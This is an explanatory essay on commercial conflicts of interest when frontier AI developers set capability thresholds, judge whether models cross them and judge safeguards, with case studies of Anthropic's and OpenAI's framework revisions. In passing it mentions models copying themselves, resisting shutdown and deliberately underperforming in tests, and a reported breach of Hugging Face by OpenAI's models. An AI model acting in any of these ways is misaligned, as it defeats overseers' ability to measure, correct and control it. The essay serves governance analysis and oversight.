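# Commercial conflicts of interest in frontier AI risk decisions: setting thresholds, judging crossings and judging safeguards

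## The three judgements a developer makes about its own model

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which develops its models at Google DeepMind. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Frontier developers therefore test a new model for dangerous abilities before they offer it to customers. No public authority in the United States or the European Union has to approve the model first. The company has a conflict of interest because it runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model, and it also earns the money that the release brings in.

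Most of these companies make such decisions under a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capabilities and sets out what the developer will do when a model has them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea in 2023, and a developer first put it into practice that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a policy of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds, levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

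Two legal texts now refer to these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In the passages that METR quotes, neither text sets the level of a threshold, so the developer chooses it.

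### One model, three judgements

Larkfield is an invented company with an invented new model, Heron. Larkfield's first judgement is threshold placement, which means deciding where a capability threshold lies, what words define it and what crossing it triggers. Larkfield did this a year before Heron existed, when it wrote that a model crosses the biological threshold if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known pathogen.

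Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets it at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Whether a model crosses either threshold depends heavily on how the developer interprets "significantly" or "meaningful", and on the baseline. If a company compared its model with whatever its rivals currently sell, the added help would shrink every year even if the model stayed the same.

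A year later Heron is ready, and Larkfield has to make the crossing determination, the judgement of whether the model has reached the threshold. It cannot ask a student to build a pathogen, so it uses a proxy test, a set of measurable tasks that stands in for the dangerous capability. The test has 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures and a pass mark of 160. Heron gets 148 right. The testers spent two weeks on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and one of them thinks Heron would pass with better tools and another month. Someone has to decide whether a score of 148 means that Heron is below the threshold.

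A test score alone cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, so a low score does not rule out a crossing. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, a high score does not establish one either, and the determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

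Suppose Larkfield decides that Heron has crossed a threshold. It must then make the safeguard judgement, which is whether the protections in place are enough. Larkfield has trained Heron to refuse dangerous requests and has put a filter in front of it. It then paid a team to attack both, and the team got a dangerous answer in four attempts out of a hundred. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk, and Larkfield has to say whether four in a hundred is acceptable. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists considerations for this step, including how well the protections work, how widely the company will offer the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and whether other public models already have the same capability with weaker protection. Google attaches no number to any of them, and concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level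 of subjective analysis".

### The release rule

The three judgements feed one rule:

> Release the model if its capability is below the threshold, or if its safeguards are sufficient.

Google words the rule most clearly. It considers a model's risk acceptable if the model has reached no threshold, or if it has reached one but the mitigations have reduced the residual risk enough and the company has secured the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.

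Let C be the model's capability, T the threshold, S the strength of the safeguards and R the strength required once the model reaches the threshold. The developer releases the model when C < T or S ≥ R. It fixes T, and usually R, when it sets the threshold. It estimates C to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and compares S with R to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

If Heron can help a novice and the filter leaks too much, the right answer is no. Larkfield can still reach a yes by being lenient in one judgement, even if it makes the other two well. It could write the threshold so that only help equal to a resident expert's counts, which would put Heron below it. With a well-placed threshold, it could stop the elicitation at two weeks and take 148 at face value. With a well-placed threshold and an honest test, it could call four successful attacks in a hundred acceptable.

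Suppose that in a case like Heron's each judgement has a one-in-ten chance of being too lenient, and any one such error leads to a wrong release. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong release is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 10%. A shared commercial motive increases the risk by making all three judgements more likely to be too lenient, not by making their errors coincide.

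The rule guards better against excessive caution. Had Heron been harmless and well protected, Larkfield would have had to be too strict about its capability and too strict about its safeguards before it wrongly held the model back. (Harmless models often have few safeguards, and then one strict error does cause a delay.)

Actual frameworks complicate the rule in a few places that matter to someone checking a decision:

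- OpenAI has two levels. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability needs them during development too. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, the company declared its model Astra the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. From then on, the case for releasing Astra had to rest on the safeguards.
- A developer can apply the safeguards for a threshold because it cannot rule out a crossing, without declaring that one happened. This is precautionary treatment, and OpenAI reports having used it. It takes the weight off the crossing determination and puts it on the safeguard judgement.
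- A developer may also argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models or other tools already make possible. OpenAI allows itself to lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, and it must remain more protective than that rival.
- Anthropic asks its executives to explain whether a model's benefits justify the risks they have identified, which gives a "yes" one more possible ground.

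### Who decides

All four companies make the final judgement internally. Meta sets out its process in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version. OpenAI relies on its Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, still names that group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the company's reviewers.

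| Developer | Who prepares or reviews the case | Who makes the final decision | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts draft a risk report; colleagues and usually trusted outsiders comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust; both must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
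| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the crossing and the safeguards and makes a recommendation | "OpenAI Leadership" | Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process |
| Google | Internal experts, with outside experts "as needed" | "The appropriate governance function" | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework |
| Meta | The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessment; research or product teams review it | The Chief AI Officer or the Director | Oversees product and regulatory compliance in general |

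One passage of Meta's framework allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and provides the Director's staff, money and computing. Google devotes a single paragraph to governance, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether the people who accept the residual risk are also responsible for the product's sales. OpenAI instructs its advisory group to keep the further steps it recommends "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible way to run a company, but it means that the reviewers weigh the business's convenience before the executives do.

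Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most unusual body in the table. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum copy of the company's 2023 text, it has five trustees, and Anthropic designed it to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The Trust was also to elect a majority of the board within four years. But on an ordinary release, it is told of the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. It votes only when the argument relies heavily on marginal risk, and the clause doesn't specify who decides whether it does.

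The people who approve a model's release may not be the ones who approve the threshold definitions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, seven offices or groups, including the general counsel and the executive leadership, can propose changes to the legal framework. The legal department runs the process, and the board's committee receives material changes "for oversight". At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates. OpenAI's rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

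Companies in other dangerous industries usually have a check on executives who want to proceed, either a risk officer with no product to sell or internal auditors who report to someone above management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Overall scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

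These numbers measure what companies have written down. A company may have a strong audit department and never mention it in its framework, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also rewritten their frameworks since. Meta now describes an internal governance function that periodically reviews its risk management, which might earn it a better mark today. Even so, the result contrasts with METR's count, in which all twelve frameworks contain something about accountability. METR recorded whether a company expresses an intention to have oversight, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored how much of that oversight the company had specified, which was usually little.

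The companies also cannot easily blame immature science for their low governance scores. A company that copied the best governance practice already present among its peers would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. This 55-point gap is the widest of the four areas that Stelling and colleagues examined. The gap is 22 points in risk analysis, where the methods are immature.

### What a lenient answer is worth, and what it risks

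The most direct gain is earlier revenue. The latest figures are unaudited run rates, which project a recent month's or quarter's sales over a year. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Axios reported at the end of September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*).

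A company that delays a release loses only the revenue the new model would have added, since its existing models keep selling. If a new model would add a hypothetical 5% to an annual run rate of $70 billion, each month of delay costs about $290 million.

Safeguards also cost money after the release. They refuse some paying customers with harmless purposes, and they use computing power that the company could sell. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin reported. Customers who need a capability now may sign with a rival that already offers it, and a developer that falls behind may find it harder to hire researchers or raise money for its next model. The commercial pressure is stronger for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, because declaring a crossing can bring delays, extra costs and a new warning to investors just as the market is setting its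 price.

Developers acknowledge the commercial pressure. Anthropic writes that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a statement of 30 November, called for all leading laboratories to prove their safeguards before each new threshold, so that careful companies do not end up commercially worse off. The proposal makes sense only if careful companies are, or might be, worse off now.

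Liability, incidents and lost trust also give a developer reasons to be cautious. The statutory penalties are small. Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine under Senate Bill 53 as $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. At a run rate of $65 billion a year, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. A serious incident would do a developer more damage than such a fine. In its legal framework, OpenAI counts any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as severe. A developer whose model had contributed to one would face lawsuits, probably new regulation, and customers who reconsidered using its products. A company that lists its shares is also accountable to investors for what it told them about such risks, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer candour.

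The balance between the gains and losses from a lenient judgement varies from one decision to the next, but the gains are usually fairly certain, arrive within months and go to the company. The losses are unlikely in any one case and may come years later, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. An executive who carefully serves the company's interests can therefore still accept more risk than the public would.

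That is a reason to expect leniency on average, but it does not predict any single decision, and some decisions on record have been strict. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI writes that its requirements slow its releases and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It also paused the training and testing of its most powerful models in September, which hurt its competitive position, according to RBC-Ukraine's report. Both accounts come from the company and so deserve some caution, though a withheld flagship is hard to fake. A strict decision can also help a developer commercially, because announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release implies that it is very capable.

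### Conflict of interest, bias and honest revision

Criticism of these decisions often confuses three different things. One is a conflict of interest, which exists when someone must make a judgement that others rely on and stands to gain from one of the answers. An outsider can establish this from public documents without examining any of the decisions. Larkfield has a conflict because it sells Heron and its executives decide whether Heron is safe to sell, and this would be true even if every answer it gave were correct.

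A decision is biased if it is more lenient than the one people with nothing to gain would have made on the same evidence. Evidence of bias therefore has to come from the decision itself. Suppose Larkfield grants the extra month of elicitation, Heron scores 163 against the pass mark of 160, and a week later Larkfield raises the mark to 170. The timing is suspicious but proves little. Much stronger evidence would be a message tying the new mark to the launch date, a written objection from a tester that nobody answered, or the discovery that Larkfield has moved pass marks four times, always upwards and always just after a model had passed.

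An honest revision can look the same to outsiders as a self-serving one. Larkfield might have learned that the answers to ten of the questions were on the public web, so a model could get them right from memory, and ordered the check before anyone knew Heron's score. That reason would justify the same correction whatever Heron scored, and for a rival's model too. Larkfield could show good faith by publishing the old threshold, the new threshold and Heron's result against each.

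A third case, between these two, is probably more common than either. The flaw in the questions is real, but nobody would have looked for it if Heron had scored 150. People examine unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, so a company can develop a consistent bias even if all its employees are honest. A reviewer who asks only whether the stated reason is true will miss this bias, so the reviewer also has to ask what Larkfield does when a model scores just below the threshold.

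Framework revisions raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or vaguer without clear justification. They point out that without change logs and stated reasons, an observer cannot easily tell whether a company has legitimately adapted its framework or retreated from its commitments.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

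The argument is serious, and someone who owned no shares in Anthropic could hold it. A company that wanted to keep releasing models would also hope to find it persuasive. An outsider can establish from the published text that Anthropic had a conflict of interest and that it revised its commitment. To say anything about bias, the outsider would need to know when the argument first came up inside the company, whether the old commitment had begun to threaten a release by then, and who argued against the change.

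Other fields with this problem rarely wait for proof of bias before acting. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties steps aside, and nobody has to show that she would have ruled wrongly. The rule is based on the conflict of interest because the conflict is visible beforehand, while outsiders often can't find evidence of bias. In frontier AI, the developer owns the records that could reveal bias (test logs, drafts of the threshold and staff objections) and in most cases decides who may read them.

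## Checking where a capability threshold was drawn

Threshold placement is the easiest of the three judgements for outsiders to examine. Developers seldom share their test logs, but they publish their thresholds and usually the revised versions too. Outsiders can see how much discretion the wording leaves the company and compare it with the wording of a year earlier.

### The choices inside a threshold

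The developer has to decide which harms count. OpenAI built its thresholds around "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The bar in OpenAI's legal framework is 50 deaths or $1 billion. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the severe harm bar is about forty times higher in casualties and two hundred times higher in money. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would meet the legal definition but not the one behind the capability thresholds. OpenAI says that a high bar directs attention to the gravest risks, and that its other safety work covers smaller ones.

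OpenAI also tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, not already possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement excludes a good deal, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to underperform deliberately in tests. OpenAI puts these abilities in its Research Categories, which it promises to study further. It lists possible responses to them but sets no thresholds.

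The developer then has to put the capability into words, and companies that worry about the same danger do this very differently. For biological weapons, Anthropic writes "significantly help" and OpenAI writes "meaningful counterfactual assistance". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London, includes excerpts with other wordings. Amazon looked for "material 'uplift' in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". Meta's first framework, since rewritten, counted a model as critical only if "a specified threat scenario would not occur without this particular model".

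Suppose 2 in 100 novices could make a pathogen with the tools of 2021, 8 in 100 with the best model now on sale, and 10 in 100 with Larkfield's Heron.

| Wording | Comparison | Likely answer for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 10 in 100 against 2 in 100 | Crossed: success is five times as likely |
| Amazon, February 2025 | 10 in 100 against 8 in 100, if "existing tools" includes rivals' models | Open to argument: the company could call two points immaterial |
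| Meta, February 2025 | Would the attack happen without Heron? | Not crossed: most of these novices could have used the rival's model |

On a literal reading of Meta's wording, neither of two equally capable models crosses the threshold, because an attacker without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

It also matters whether a threshold's conditions are joined by "and" or "or". A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention. A model that does all this but needs an occasional hint from a person doesn't meet that condition. It could still cross the threshold by meeting the second, which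 is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

Few thresholds contain a number. The clearest number in OpenAI's framework is in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold if it produces a generation's worth of progress (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3) in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Someone still has to decide what counts as a generation, and a company can confirm the speed-up only after those months have passed. OpenAI pairs this with an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which has no number. Anthropic reworded its comparable threshold, for AI-accelerated research, in 2026.

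Proxy tests also have numerical cutoffs. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold, but its framework doesn't give them. A developer can therefore change where the threshold falls in practice by replacing a test, without changing its published policy.

A threshold can refer to absolute risk, the total amount, or to marginal risk, the increase over a baseline. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk sensible in general and easier to measure, since catastrophes are too rare to give reliable absolute figures. The baseline might be human performance, the state of the world at some date, the company's previous model or a competitor's. OpenAI uses fixed dates as baselines in its thresholds, 2021 for biology and 2024 for AI research. But its advisory group also considers competitors' models and their protections when it judges whether OpenAI's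 own safeguards are enough, so that later judgment can still shift as competitors change.

Finally, the developer decides what a crossing triggers. At OpenAI, a High rating in biology requires tighter security, and protections against misuse before release. For a High rating in AI self-improvement, the guidelines beside the threshold list only the security controls. At the Critical level in all three areas, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company has much more reason to avoid crossing a threshold that stops development than one that adds security work, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the thresholds that have the most serious consequences for the developer.

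### Clauses that refer to rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. The idea spread quickly after Anthropic broadened a narrow emergency exception in October 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their versions in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

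Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. To lower its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI must confirm the rival's conduct, announce the change and stay better protected than the rival. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Google's September 2025 text allowed it to adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

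Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison when they assess a model's capability. Microsoft counts the help a model gives beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The effect is harder to see from outside than when OpenAI lowers its safeguards under its clause, which it has to disclose. If a company's threshold already takes rivals' models into account, its own model doesn't cross the threshold and the company has nothing to announce.

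By the companies' reasoning, if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, protecting Heron inconveniences Larkfield's customers and may save nobody. Anthropic wrote that the extra risk attributable to it would be small, and OpenAI wrote that a rival's conduct could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce the danger. Google argued that some protections benefit society only if the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitively reasonable, but add that companies may also fear a competitive disadvantage. None of the frameworks gave this as a reason.

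Their main objection is that a company would struggle to establish the facts it needs, namely that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Developers find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A company knows less about a rival's model, and some of the rival's protections are invisible to users. Overrating the rival's capability and underrating its safeguards are also convenient errors, because both allow the company to spend less on its own safeguards.

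Even with perfect information, the argument would not hold in every case. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents, such as harmful health advice, increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. The argument is weakest for loss of human control. If each of two models carried an independent 1% chance of it, the combined chance would be almost 2%.

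Standards could then fall across the industry. If one company were careless, the others could quickly relax their own standards to avoid a disadvantage. The decline could also be gradual, with each company accepting an increase in risk that looks small beside the current level. If five companies in turn each raised the total risk by 10%, it would end up 61% higher.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows such a decline but doesn't prevent it. If OpenAI normally required safeguards that scored 90 on some scale of protection and the rival's scored 40, safeguards that scored 41 would keep the promise. Any further limit has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides what "meaningfully" means in that condition.

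The policy brief by Williams and colleagues, which was not formally peer reviewed, bases its argument on the texts of the frameworks and reports no case of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. It also argues that companies have a legal reason for restraint, because a company that recognises a danger, protects against it and then relaxes its safeguards in response to a competitor will find it hard to claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable.

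### A test for revisions

An outsider cannot show that a threshold is in the wrong place without knowing where it should be, and experts do not agree on that. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a team that included Oxford researchers, reports how specialists responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. But they reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold.

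The survey measures what experts expect, not how often companies skew their thresholds for commercial reasons. About 118 people answered the item on conflicts of interest. Most of the invitations went to a network that advises the OECD, so the sample leans towards people who already work on AI policy. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

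A change to a threshold is easier to judge than the threshold's level, because nobody can say with authority where a threshold belongs, but the company's old and new thresholds can be compared with each other. The following procedure needs only public documents, except in the second step.

1. Collect the dated versions and compare the texts themselves. Look especially for what has gone, because announcements tend to feature what is new.
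2. Set the dates of the revisions beside the dates of model tests and releases. Release dates are public. The date on which the company first saw a new model's scores matters more and is usually private, so a director or auditor should ask for it.
3. Apply the old wording to the new model. If the old text would have held the model back and the new text does not, the revision decided the release.
4. Write down whether each change makes the framework stricter, looser or neither. If corrections were equally likely to go either way, four loosening changes in a row would happen by chance one time in sixteen. Real corrections are not coin tosses, but a long run in one direction needs an explanation.
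5. Read the stated reasons last, after forming a view of what changed. Check whether the company gave the same reasons to different audiences.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, version 2.0 in October 2024, two smaller revisions in 2025, and version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

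| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause if protections were not ready for the next level | In an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | To apply the required safeguards at each threshold | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections |
| February 2026 | To publish risk reports and a safety roadmap, and to keep its own commitments apart from its recommendations to the industry | The earlier pause pledge is gone, and an appendix sets out commitments related to competitors |

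The 2023 emergency clause was extremely narrow. Its example was a bad actor scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help defend against. The 2024 clause required only a competitor with weaker protections. Anthropic loosened the conditions at each major revision, so the pledge had already become conditional before the company removed it. Critics who describe the February rewrite as the end of an unconditional promise overlook this.

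Successive versions of Anthropic's policy have weakened its obligation to pause and required it to explain more. Suppose a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are finished, while a rival is selling something similar without protection. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would have to pause unless the situation amounted to an emergency. Under the 2025 text, it could lower its requirements and continue if it publicly stated how large the overall risk was. Under the 2026 text, it must explain the risks and its reasons for going ahead, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument relies heavily on marginal risk.

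Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy as a way to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by the news site Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These reasons are compatible, but the last is the most revealing. In October 2025, four months before Anthropic named competition as a ground for dropping its pledge, Williams and colleagues could find no framework that openly named competitive disadvantage as a ground for weaker safeguards.

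A commercial reason can also be a safety reason here, because the argument about pausing alone depends on competition. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, which suggests that the old pledge was not blocking a release, but only internal records could confirm that.

Changes since then have increased oversight. In version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company chooses, and it formalised regular briefings for the Trust. These changes do not restore the pledge, so a reviewer should record whether each change strengthened or weakened the framework rather than give the whole framework one mark.

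### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI (2023) issued its first Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, has a change log of twelve items, most with some explanation. Many developers offer less, and the log makes it fairly quick to compare the two versions.

Several changes loosened the framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying that its harms do not fit the new definition of severe harm and mostly need society-wide solutions. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to the Research Categories because outsiders cannot fully study weapons development without classified information. It also moved most of what it had called model autonomy there, because it considered the threat models immature. It gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous testing, and it added the clause about rivals. Fortune (2025) described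 this clause more bluntly than the text does, as a willingness to release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause allows weaker safeguards under several conditions, but safeguards must still sufficiently reduce the risk.

Other changes made the framework stricter or clearer. OpenAI introduced two standard documents, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, and gave more detail on how testers should bring out a model's full ability. The forum review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewer was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and complained that the safeguards sections did not specify how much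 assurance OpenAI needs.

The most disputed change is OpenAI's deletion of the "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI wrote in its log that these levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. But Fortune reports that the old rule barred the release of any model above "medium risk", so at least one of them marked the line for release. OpenAI could answer that the High threshold still marks that line. Even so, outsiders lost a published scale that would have shown a model approaching it.

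OpenAI also stopped rerunning its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, a method it describes in its log as flawed. The criticism is reasonable, because a model that refuses every dangerous question in a test gets a low score even if an attacker could talk it out of refusing within hours. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard more thoroughly, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is probably better science, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

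OpenAI wrote in the same document that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. So no model had crossed the new thresholds when OpenAI adopted them. That is a much better time to revise thresholds than just after a bad test result, but a company that close to building such systems also has a good idea of which rules will soon become expensive to follow.

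### OpenAI since August 2026

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a crossing, and restated the definition in essentially the words of April 2025. It had not moved the threshold when a valuable model came close, and on 1 September it declared the threshold crossed. The plain-language summary in OpenAI's announcement was, if anything, easier to satisfy than the definition. It used "without a person guiding each step" where the framework has "without human intervention", and left out the requirement to cover every level of severity.

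It is less clear what the crossing triggered. The April 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place and pause internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused.

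OpenAI has two defences against the charge that it slowed work it had promised to halt. First, until 1 September it had not concluded that the threshold was crossed, only that it could not rule this out. Second, the clause requires it to have "specified" the safeguards, so it may continue once it has written down an adequate standard. The 1 September announcement has a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities, so a reviewer should ask for the date OpenAI settled that standard and a list of the Astra work that ran before then.

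The defences do not cover another sentence in the old text, where OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Sixteen months later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and linked to the April 2025 version as the framework it had applied. OpenAI had not promised the update, which was supposed to prepare for this situation, but it had said it expected to make one.

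The update still seems to be unpublished. Constantin reported a rewrite, but OpenAI's own post of 18 August said that it "will evolve" the document to cover training as well as deployment. The company cited Astra, its models' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and rapid progress in its research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

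In a blog post on 18 November, OpenAI described a process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. These reviews start earlier in development than the routine reviews of 2025. But the Safety Advisory Group's role may be weaker. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, while the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing every release the framework covers. This wording is weak evidence of a change until the new framework appears, because a blog post may be worded more loosely than a policy.

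When OpenAI publishes its new Preparedness Framework, a reviewer can apply both the April 2025 version and the new one to Astra, and see whether a Critical rating still requires OpenAI to halt development, who has to review the case, and whether the clause about rival developers has expanded.

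## Checking whether a model has crossed the threshold

Most of what outsiders learn about a crossing comes from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. The developer reaches its verdict in five steps. It chooses proxy tests, elicits the model's best performance, compares the scores with a cut-off and asks experts or staff what the scores mean. Then it declares that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the company cannot rule out a crossing. The developer can be lenient at any step, and this usually leaves evidence.

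### Choosing the tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company chose its cyber tests. OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits (ways to take advantage of a software flaw), automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It tested the first with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, the second with its own emulated networks, called Cyber Range, and the third with CVE-Bench, a public collection of real flaws in web applications. Cyber Range has no defenders who might notice and interrupt the model. Because of gaps like this, OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

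A lenient developer could choose a test that misses the easiest route to harm. Larkfield's 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures would miss a model that is mediocre at troubleshooting but excellent at planning the whole project. Anyone with both documents can check for this by comparing the threshold's wording with what the test measures. A reviewer should also look for tests that have disappeared since the last system card and for tasks the developer skipped. OpenAI ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, citing infrastructure problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on them. Its score on all 40 could have been anywhere from about 77% to 92%. The omission didn't help OpenAI here, because the company counted the test as passed, but a reviewer should question a similar omission if the developer concludes that the threshold was not crossed.

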